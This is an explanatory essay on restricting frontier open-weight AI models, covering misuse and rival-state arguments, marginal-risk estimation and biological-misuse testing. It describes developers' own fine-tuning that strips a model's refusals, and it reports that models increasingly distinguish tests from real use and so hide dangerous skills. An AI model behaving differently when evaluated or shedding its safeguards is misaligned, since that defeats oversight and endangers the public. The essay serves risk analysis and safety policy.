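# Should Access to Frontier AI Model Weights Be Restricted? The Arguments from Misuse and from Rival States

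## What model weights are and why some want them restricted

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, study and alter the model without the help or consent of the company that trained it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and let people use the models only through a service.

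Companies, officials and researchers disagree about whether anyone should publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Those who favour restriction give two main reasons. The first is that criminals or terrorists could use a published model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the model itself could behave in harmful ways its makers never intended. The second is that authoritarian states could use the best models to gain a decisive advantage. Some who favour restriction would also limit paid use of the strongest models to approved people. Opponents answer that published weights spread the benefits of AI, keep a handful of companies from controlling it and give defenders the tools that attackers will have anyway.

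### How a model becomes a file

A language model generates text by doing arithmetic. Software cuts the user's words into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and, after a simple adjustment, passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every piece of text that could come next. The software uses these scores to pick a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this process inference, and it happens every time someone uses a chatbot.

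Developers set a model's weights through training. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and compares its prediction at each point with the text that actually comes next. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If L is the error and η a small step size, the weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns grammar, programming, chemistry and many things its developer might not want it to learn. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system costs hundreds of millions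 of dollars.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights and uses a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals are stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge, so anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. Other safeguards, including filters on what users type, account monitoring and bans for abuse, run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them.

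Training produces a file that is surprisingly portable given its cost. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, so the whole model fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it is harder. Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerator chips in its announcement, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026). Few individuals own such a cluster, but they can rent one or pay a provider that has set the model up. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers selling access to K3 through a single marketplace.

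### Why a download differs from every other kind of access

Bengio and colleagues arrange the ways of sharing a model on a scale, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through the developer's own app or site | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
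| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model anywhere | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Also examine how the developer built it | BLOOM |

People can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, but its licence may restrict what they do with them, which is why careful writers avoid calling such models open source. Moonshot's licence for K3, for instance, requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their training data and code private.

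The biggest difference in the table is between fine-tuning through an API and open weights. For API fine-tuning and every row above it, each request passes through machines that the developer controls or supervises. The developer can read the request, block it, close the account, replace the model overnight with a repaired version or switch it off. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island*. A government could not have taken the models offline if thousands of people had already downloaded their weights.

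A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find another upload or keep a private copy. The developer also cannot see how people use the model, because their requests never reach its servers. If it publishes a corrected version, it cannot make people switch, and somebody who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

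Legitimate users often want open weights for these same reasons. A business can keep confidential records on its own machines and build on a model that no supplier can withdraw. However, a developer that withholds weights and later decides it was overcautious can still publish them, but it cannot take them back if it discovers a danger after release. This is a good reason to examine a model before release, though it does not show that any particular model is dangerous.

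### The argument from misuse and misalignment

People who make this argument seldom write out every step. It needs at least four premises:

1. A frontier model can do serious harm, either by helping someone who wants to cause it or by acting against the intentions of its developers and users (misalignment).
2. Publishing the weights adds to that harm, beyond what search engines, existing models and other tools already make possible. Researchers call the addition marginal risk.
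3. Safeguards do not hold once outsiders have the weights.
4. Restricting the weights prevents more harm than it costs.

The conclusion that developers should not publish such weights freely depends on all four premises. A model might contain detailed information about pathogens but add nothing to what a patient reader could find in a library, and withholding it would then protect nobody. If tampering could not remove a model's refusals, a developer could publish the model and rely on those refusals to prevent misuse. Someone could also accept the first three premises but reject restriction because defenders, researchers and small companies would lose too much from it.

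The misuse argument applies only to models above some level of ability, and most open-weight models presumably fall below that level. It applies regardless of the developer's nationality, because a file that can help someone make a weapon can do so whether a Chinese or an American company uploaded it.

### The argument from rival states

Here three premises carry the weight:

1. A lead in AI matters greatly, because the most capable models bring large military, economic and intelligence advantages.
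2. Some states would abuse such an advantage, against other countries or against their own people.
3. Withholding weights from those states, and perhaps any use of the models, preserves the lead of the countries that withhold them.

Any government can download published weights, so this argument is also a reason not to publish them. But the two arguments support different restrictions. Someone worried about misuse wants to keep a dangerous model from unvetted people everywhere, including Americans, while someone worried about rival states could accept free use within the United States if the weights could be kept there. The third premise concerns models that the rival does not already have, so it gives an American company a reason to guard its weights but has no obvious bearing on a Chinese company that publishes its own.

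The two arguments also differ in who might cooperate. The Chinese government has as much to fear from a home-made epidemic as the American government does, and could in principle agree to limits on models that make such an epidemic easier to cause, but it has no reason to help preserve an American lead in AI.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI set an early precedent for withholding model weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the technical term for weights and a few related numbers), in *Better language models and their implications*. It published only a much smaller version, citing the risk of misuse for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

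Meta tried partial restriction in February 2023, giving the weights of LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later complained to Meta about the leak in a U.S. Senate letter (2023). In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

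In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the models then available. It said restrictions could follow if later evidence warranted them (NTIA, 2024).

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1 in January 2025. It performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on a number of benchmarks, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day, GZERO Media reported. Americans had mostly worried about their own weights going abroad, but now they also had to decide what to do about good Chinese weights coming in. Moonshot's Kimi K3 made that decision more pressing in July 2026. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but in blind tests developers preferred it to every leading American model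 for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

### The exchange of July 2026

Within days of K3's debut, the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, four days after those reports, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter against restricting open weights. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, pointed out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, signed over the following weekend. The copy on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now lists more than 200 names.

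The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. On security, they concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models are also risky because intruders can steal them, they can fail in ways outsiders never see, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the law on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to target unlawful copying rather than the technique itself.

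Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, answered on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He described two "nightmare scenarios". In the one that worries him most, an authoritarian government builds models more powerful than America's and uses them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. In the other, people misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or the models turn out to have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in the second scenario but are irrelevant to the first, because the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and never publishes.

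Amodei asks for three measures:

- governments should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop the smuggling of them;
- they should crack down on industrial-scale distillation;
- every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese weights would serve neither purpose, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That seems right, because everyone else could still get the weights and the ban would take nothing away from the Chinese state.

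The two sides disagree less than their quarrel suggested. Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, and about a targeted legal response to distillation. He objects to two claims he attributes to the signatories, that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where he fears that an attacker could prepare a virus quickly while vaccines and other defences take years. The letter's wording is less absolute than he suggests. Its signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

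They disagree mainly about who has to prove what, and when. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei wants evidence before release, because published weights cannot be withdrawn. Though he denies seeking a ban, his position implies a restriction on at least those open-weight models that fail a mandatory test. He does not say what should happen to them, but the test would achieve little if developers could publish the weights anyway.

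Both sides stand to gain from the policies they favour. Anthropic sells access to closed models, was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to go public. Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect that business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his aim. Nvidia, which opposes restrictions, profits from every additional model that needs chips, as Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Many other signatories rent out computing power or build products on models they would rather not pay frontier prices for. OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, since they sell closed models and signed anyway, though signing required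 little of them. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims against outside evidence, but they don't make any of the claims false.

The US government has so far not imposed a general ban. In August it reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for. By mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

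### The order of the questions

Most of the premises are factual claims, and some are worth examining only if others hold. The first question is how much a single release adds to what attackers can already do. Biology and cyberattacks need separate answers because attackers face such different obstacles in each. If the addition is large, the next questions are whether safeguards remain effective against someone who holds the weights, and whether a misaligned model becomes more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. The argument from rival states depends on separate evidence about how much a lead matters, and whether withholding weights preserves it when a rival can steal, distil or independently develop the same abilities. Comparing the benefits of restriction with its harms requires all of these answers. If restriction still looks worthwhile for some models, the remaining questions are who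 should get access to them and who should have the authority to decide.

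## Estimating what one release adds to the risk

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an analyst has to compare a future in which anyone can download the weights with one in which nobody can.

### From a threat to a comparison

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a way of estimating marginal risk that later risk frameworks still cite. They adapted it from computer security. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time, because a label such as "cybersecurity" lumps together quite different things, such as finding flaws in software and writing malware. There are six steps:

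1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of added risk, meaning something that attackers could not do before and that existing defences would not stop.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with help from the same models.
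6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases and got opposite answers. The first was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had long had tools for this, but defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws in their own code. There was no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models, so they rated the added risk as low. The second case was sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000. Open-weight image models still made the problem much worse, because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill, and run it on a laptop. For this case, they found considerable added risk and few promising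 defences.

The sixth step shows that the first answer is fragile, because that answer assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that more capable models do not upset the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions were about the models of early 2024, so an analyst has to check them again for each new generation.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were insufficient to prove that open-weight models had increased the risk. Such studies are not evidence of safety either, because nobody knows what the missing comparisons would have shown.

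The method is useful in practice because nobody knows how likely a catastrophic attack is in absolute terms. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that researchers can often make a meaningful comparison anyway. An experiment might find that people with a model complete a dangerous task twice as often as people with a search engine, regardless of how many people would ever try it. Bengio and colleagues accept marginal risk as one approach to judging open releases, but they caution that a model's effect after release depends on circumstances that are hard to predict, and that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases.

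Even a sound estimate would not settle whether to publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also leaves out scenarios in which an AI system seizes control.

### A worked example

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as two linked tasks: building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. The six steps above mostly do the first. The second needs numbers, and in its simplest form the sum is:

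added harm per year = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real threat. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt some kind of attack, that the release would raise their success rate from 1% to 3%, and that each success does $500 million of damage. The release then adds 20 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $200 million, to the $100 million of harm expected each year without it.

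Withholding the model would save $200 million a year only as long as nobody else publishes one as good. If somebody does so after five months, withholding avoids 5/12 of the annual figure, about $83 million. Defenders may also use the delay to make repairs. If early access to the closed model lets them hold the success rate at 2% instead of 3% for the first year after the other model arrives, they avoid another $100 million. This counts as a gain from withholding only if they would have made those repairs later, or not at all, after an open release.

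The answer moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Added harm per year | Harm avoided by a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $83 million |
| Success rate rises only to 1.2% | $20 million | $8 million |
| Ten more groups try because the model exists | $350 million | $146 million |
| Each success costs $2 billion | $800 million | $333 million |
| Defenders use the weights to prevent $120 million of harm a year | $80 million | $33 million |
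| Defenders use the weights to prevent $250 million of harm a year | −$50 million | −$21 million |

In the last row, the release makes the world safer, so withholding the weights does damage. Supporters of open weights often have a case like this in mind, and the calculation can in principle include it. But the release should get credit only for preventing harm that defenders could not have prevented through the developer's paid service. For example, a bank that can check its code just as well through an API gains nothing extra from downloading the weights.

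A small chance of mass death can outweigh all these figures. If the release also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm from the epidemic is $1 billion a year, five times the $200 million from everything else. At 1 in 50,000 the two are equal, and at 1 in a million the epidemic adds only $10 million. So two people who agree about every ordinary attack can still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the epidemic's expected harm, because neither can measure its probability.

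Someone who relies on the catastrophic term to justify restriction needs some evidence that the model helps the attacker more than the defender. Being able to imagine a catastrophe isn't enough. If open weights gave researchers an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stopping a natural epidemic of the same size, that benefit would cancel the catastrophic term.

### How soon another model arrives

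The five months in the example stand for the capability lag, which researchers estimate by comparing open-weight and closed models on the same tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model and the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

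CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from school examinations. The models are the pupils and the test tasks are the questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then plotted ability against release date to measure how far the Chinese trend lagged behind the American one. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and every additional 200 points of ability triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 12.5 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

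DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad after seeing the scores.

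Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a shorter average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Under a stricter definition, which required the open-weight model to score higher than the leading model, the lag was six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be wider because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

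A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, describes another method, which is to count the months between a closed model first passing a given test score and an open-weight model doing the same. This method leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet, so it probably understates the lag. Lags also vary by subject. For cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven.

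With lags of four and eight months, withholding the model in the example avoids $67 million and $133 million respectively. But these lags apply only to a company considering whether to publish a frontier model. For a developer whose model is already some months behind, the relevant lag is the wait for the next comparable open-weight model, which can be very short. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026 with a score of 148.2, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed on 11 February with 146.6, a difference well within the margin of error. If Moonshot alone had held back, an open-weight model of this level would have arrived about 15 days later, a delay that avoids $8 million in the example.

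### Ten harmless releases

Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the attackers' success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Each release adds $20 million of expected harm a year, so a regulator who tolerates anything below $25 million would approve all ten. Together they raise the success rate from 1% to 3% and add $200 million, the same amount that looked alarming when it came from one model. Williams and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, as does *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

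The regulator misses the total because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. When the tenth model is published, attackers are 2 points better off than under the first baseline but 0.2 points better off than under the second. According to the paper, AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

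Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. The tenth developer could prevent 0.2 points by holding back alone, while a government could have prevented 2 points with a rule that bound all ten. A low marginal risk is therefore a fair excuse for a single company but a weak argument against regulation. A government that can bind only some of the ten falls between these two cases.

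The excuse is even easier to make when risks overlap. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to virus laboratories, one of which has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic and may feel reassured because the others are careless. In a reply to critics, its author gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Without any one of them it would still be 96%, so each could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points to the risk of a near-certain disaster.

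Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones, but they tend to do so to keep standards high. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport regulation principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one, and they find it hard to imagine an airline asking to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Yet of the 13 AI companies that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred in some way to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. A published model with weak safeguards could therefore lead closed developers to weaken theirs, an effect the worked example does not include.

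### Missing data and misleading tests

Past events are little help in estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. If an attack is equally likely every year and none has happened in 30 years, an annual chance of nearly 10% is still consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out the 1 in 50,000 chance from the example would require about 150,000 years without an attack and with no change in technology. Analysts therefore have to rely on expert judgement and on tests of what models can do.

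Those tests may understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous skill can go unnoticed before release. If the weights are open, attackers can also remove the model's refusals, train it on specialised material or connect it to better software a year later. Testing only the finished product therefore gives a minimum estimate of what the weights can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a warning by the machine-learning professor David Krueger that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe.

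Despite this weakness, a test in which the model gives attackers substantial help is good evidence against release. Finding no help is weaker evidence for release, and how much weaker depends on how hard the testers tried.

### Deciding in advance who the attacker is

A test result also means little unless developers specify the attacker they have in mind. Zhang finds that they often leave this implicit, and proposes that, before testing, they describe the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and available time. The proposal follows the practice of medical trials, in which researchers write down their analysis plan before they see the data so that they cannot change the question to fit the results. Zhang thinks open-weight developers need such profiles most, since they cannot correct a mistake after release.

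The profiles can change the sum considerably. Suppose two expert teams each have a chance of success that rises from 30% to 32% with the model, and 1,000 novices each have a chance that rises from 0.1% to 1%. The model adds 0.04 expected successes among the experts and 9 among the novices. A company that tested only whether its model could help experts would miss nearly all of the added risk. Experts could instead account for most of the added risk if only they can carry out the most destructive attacks.

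Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, bring attackers, capabilities and defences together. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, and it appeared in November 2026. It has four dimensions:

- the deployment environment, including whatever oversight exists where people run the model;
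- the threat source, meaning the people or faults that could cause harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without additional safeguards;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same weights could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but unacceptable in one that does not. This is a problem because a developer cannot publish them in only one country.

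Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's own. An open release reaches all four at once, and they can also help one another. For example, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and upload the altered model, which an ordinary user then only has to download. Under their framework, an open-weight model therefore crosses a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Developers should also judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves at release.

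The result places a model in one of three zones. A green model can be released with documentation and basic safety practices. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, perhaps to approved researchers first. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Z.ai followed something like the yellow procedure with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

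Tse and colleagues give no figure for how much lower the thresholds should be. They recommend a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, so two developers could apply the framework honestly and disagree about the same model. Z.ai's role also matters because it helped write rules for the kind of releases it makes, although the rules are stricter than the law requires of it in most places.

A more serious weakness is that the amount of scrutiny depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them should face outside audits and the most intensive testing, while those well below them need only light checks. If closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed an audit one year may need only light checks the next, even though it could do just as much harm. The framework's fixed red lines partly guard against this, and Tse and colleagues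 want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated releases have changed the right threshold.

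## Testing the risk of biological misuse

A biological attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, knows what to make and how, has the practical skill to make it, and can get the materials. A chatbot can supply knowledge and talk a beginner through some of the practical work, but it can't do the lab work itself or provide the materials. Its effect on intent is harder to predict. It probably won't make a peaceful person want to kill, but it might convince someone who already wants to that they could carry out an attack.

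The chances of getting past each of these obstacles multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who try find out what they need to know, 5% of those can do the laboratory work, and 20% of those can get the materials. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.5%. Removing an obstacle that a share p of people already get past multiplies this chance by 1/p. A model that answered every question perfectly would therefore at most double it, to 1%, while removing the skill obstacle would multiply it by 20. Because a model's danger depends on which obstacle stops people, testing the wrong one can be badly misleading.

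History suggests that a lack of practical skill stops many would-be attackers. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and intended to kill, but its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, though it did kill people with sarin, a chemical weapon.

### Examinations, expert exercises and laboratory trials

Developers test for biological risk in three main ways, and Zhang points out that each rests on a different assumption about the attacker. The cheapest is an examination, in which a model answers questions about virology or finds the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and testers compare its score with that of human experts. They can repeat this on every new model within days. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but the questions come from experts who know the technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask,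 or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

In an expert exercise, biologists work with the model on a difficult problem and other specialists grade what they produce. This more closely resembles misuse by a skilled team, whose members can reject bad suggestions and build on good ones. The results depend on the opinions of a few graders, and usually nobody tests the plan in a laboratory.

A laboratory trial measures how well people carry out practical lab work. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model and count how many succeed. These trials provide the best evidence about beginners, but they take months, have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, and test models that may be out of date by the time the results appear. Developers combine the methods. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran expert exercises, trials of how much the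 model helped people, and automated tests.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. The five tasks together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants received goals and safety training, but no protocols or help from staff.

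Chance decided who got the models. The 76 people in one group had the ordinary internet with every known chatbot blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from three companies:

- Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series;
- Google's Gemini 2.5 series;
- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added to the list when they came out in August. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, so blocked questions do not explain the results.

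The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without.

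The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes in either group, the trial could detect only very large effects. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

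The more detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. After the results were in, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a model raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of any benefit at about 86%.

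The participants' accounts help explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells or a steady hand look like. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and beginners did not know enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and the group's trust in them fell over the weeks.

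The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But it was harder in other ways, because participants could use the models only during sessions, had just four hours of training in using them, and could not ask another person for help.

The larger problem is that the models are now about a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models make fewer mistakes, specialised biology tools have appeared, and people have had more practice with chatbots. The trial is good evidence that models with excellent examination scores did not give beginners a virologist's skills in 2025. It can't show that this is still true of December 2026 models, and nobody has published a trial of the same size with them.

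### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the weights. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model.

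In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore did the retraining themselves. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer questions from collections of expert biology material, some of which OpenAI had never published.

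OpenAI measured the retrained gpt-oss against a level it calls "High", at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The model did very well on written biology questions but fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and below it on the company's other biology tests. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High either, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

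Wallace and colleagues also estimated the marginal risk by running the same tests on DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. The retrained version of gpt-oss generally scored highest, by small margins. On four tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it beat DeepSeek's model by about 3 to 5 points. They concluded that publishing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

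This is a better test than most developers have carried out, because it examines the model an attacker would end up with. If anything, the comparison overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, since the researchers did not retrain the rival models in the same way. The result is less reassuring because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology by the time of the study, so gpt-oss was only slightly behind a model that the company thought dangerous enough to need extra protection. gpt-oss also added a little to what a growing number of open-weight models could already do, and ten such releases could together be harmful even if each was harmless on its own.

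All of these tests took place on a computer. If high-scoring models help beginners as little as they did in the laboratory trial, even the retrained gpt-oss might help them less than its results suggest. But a professional team would not have the beginners' difficulties, and both groups can download open weights.

### Newer models and Anthropic's thresholds

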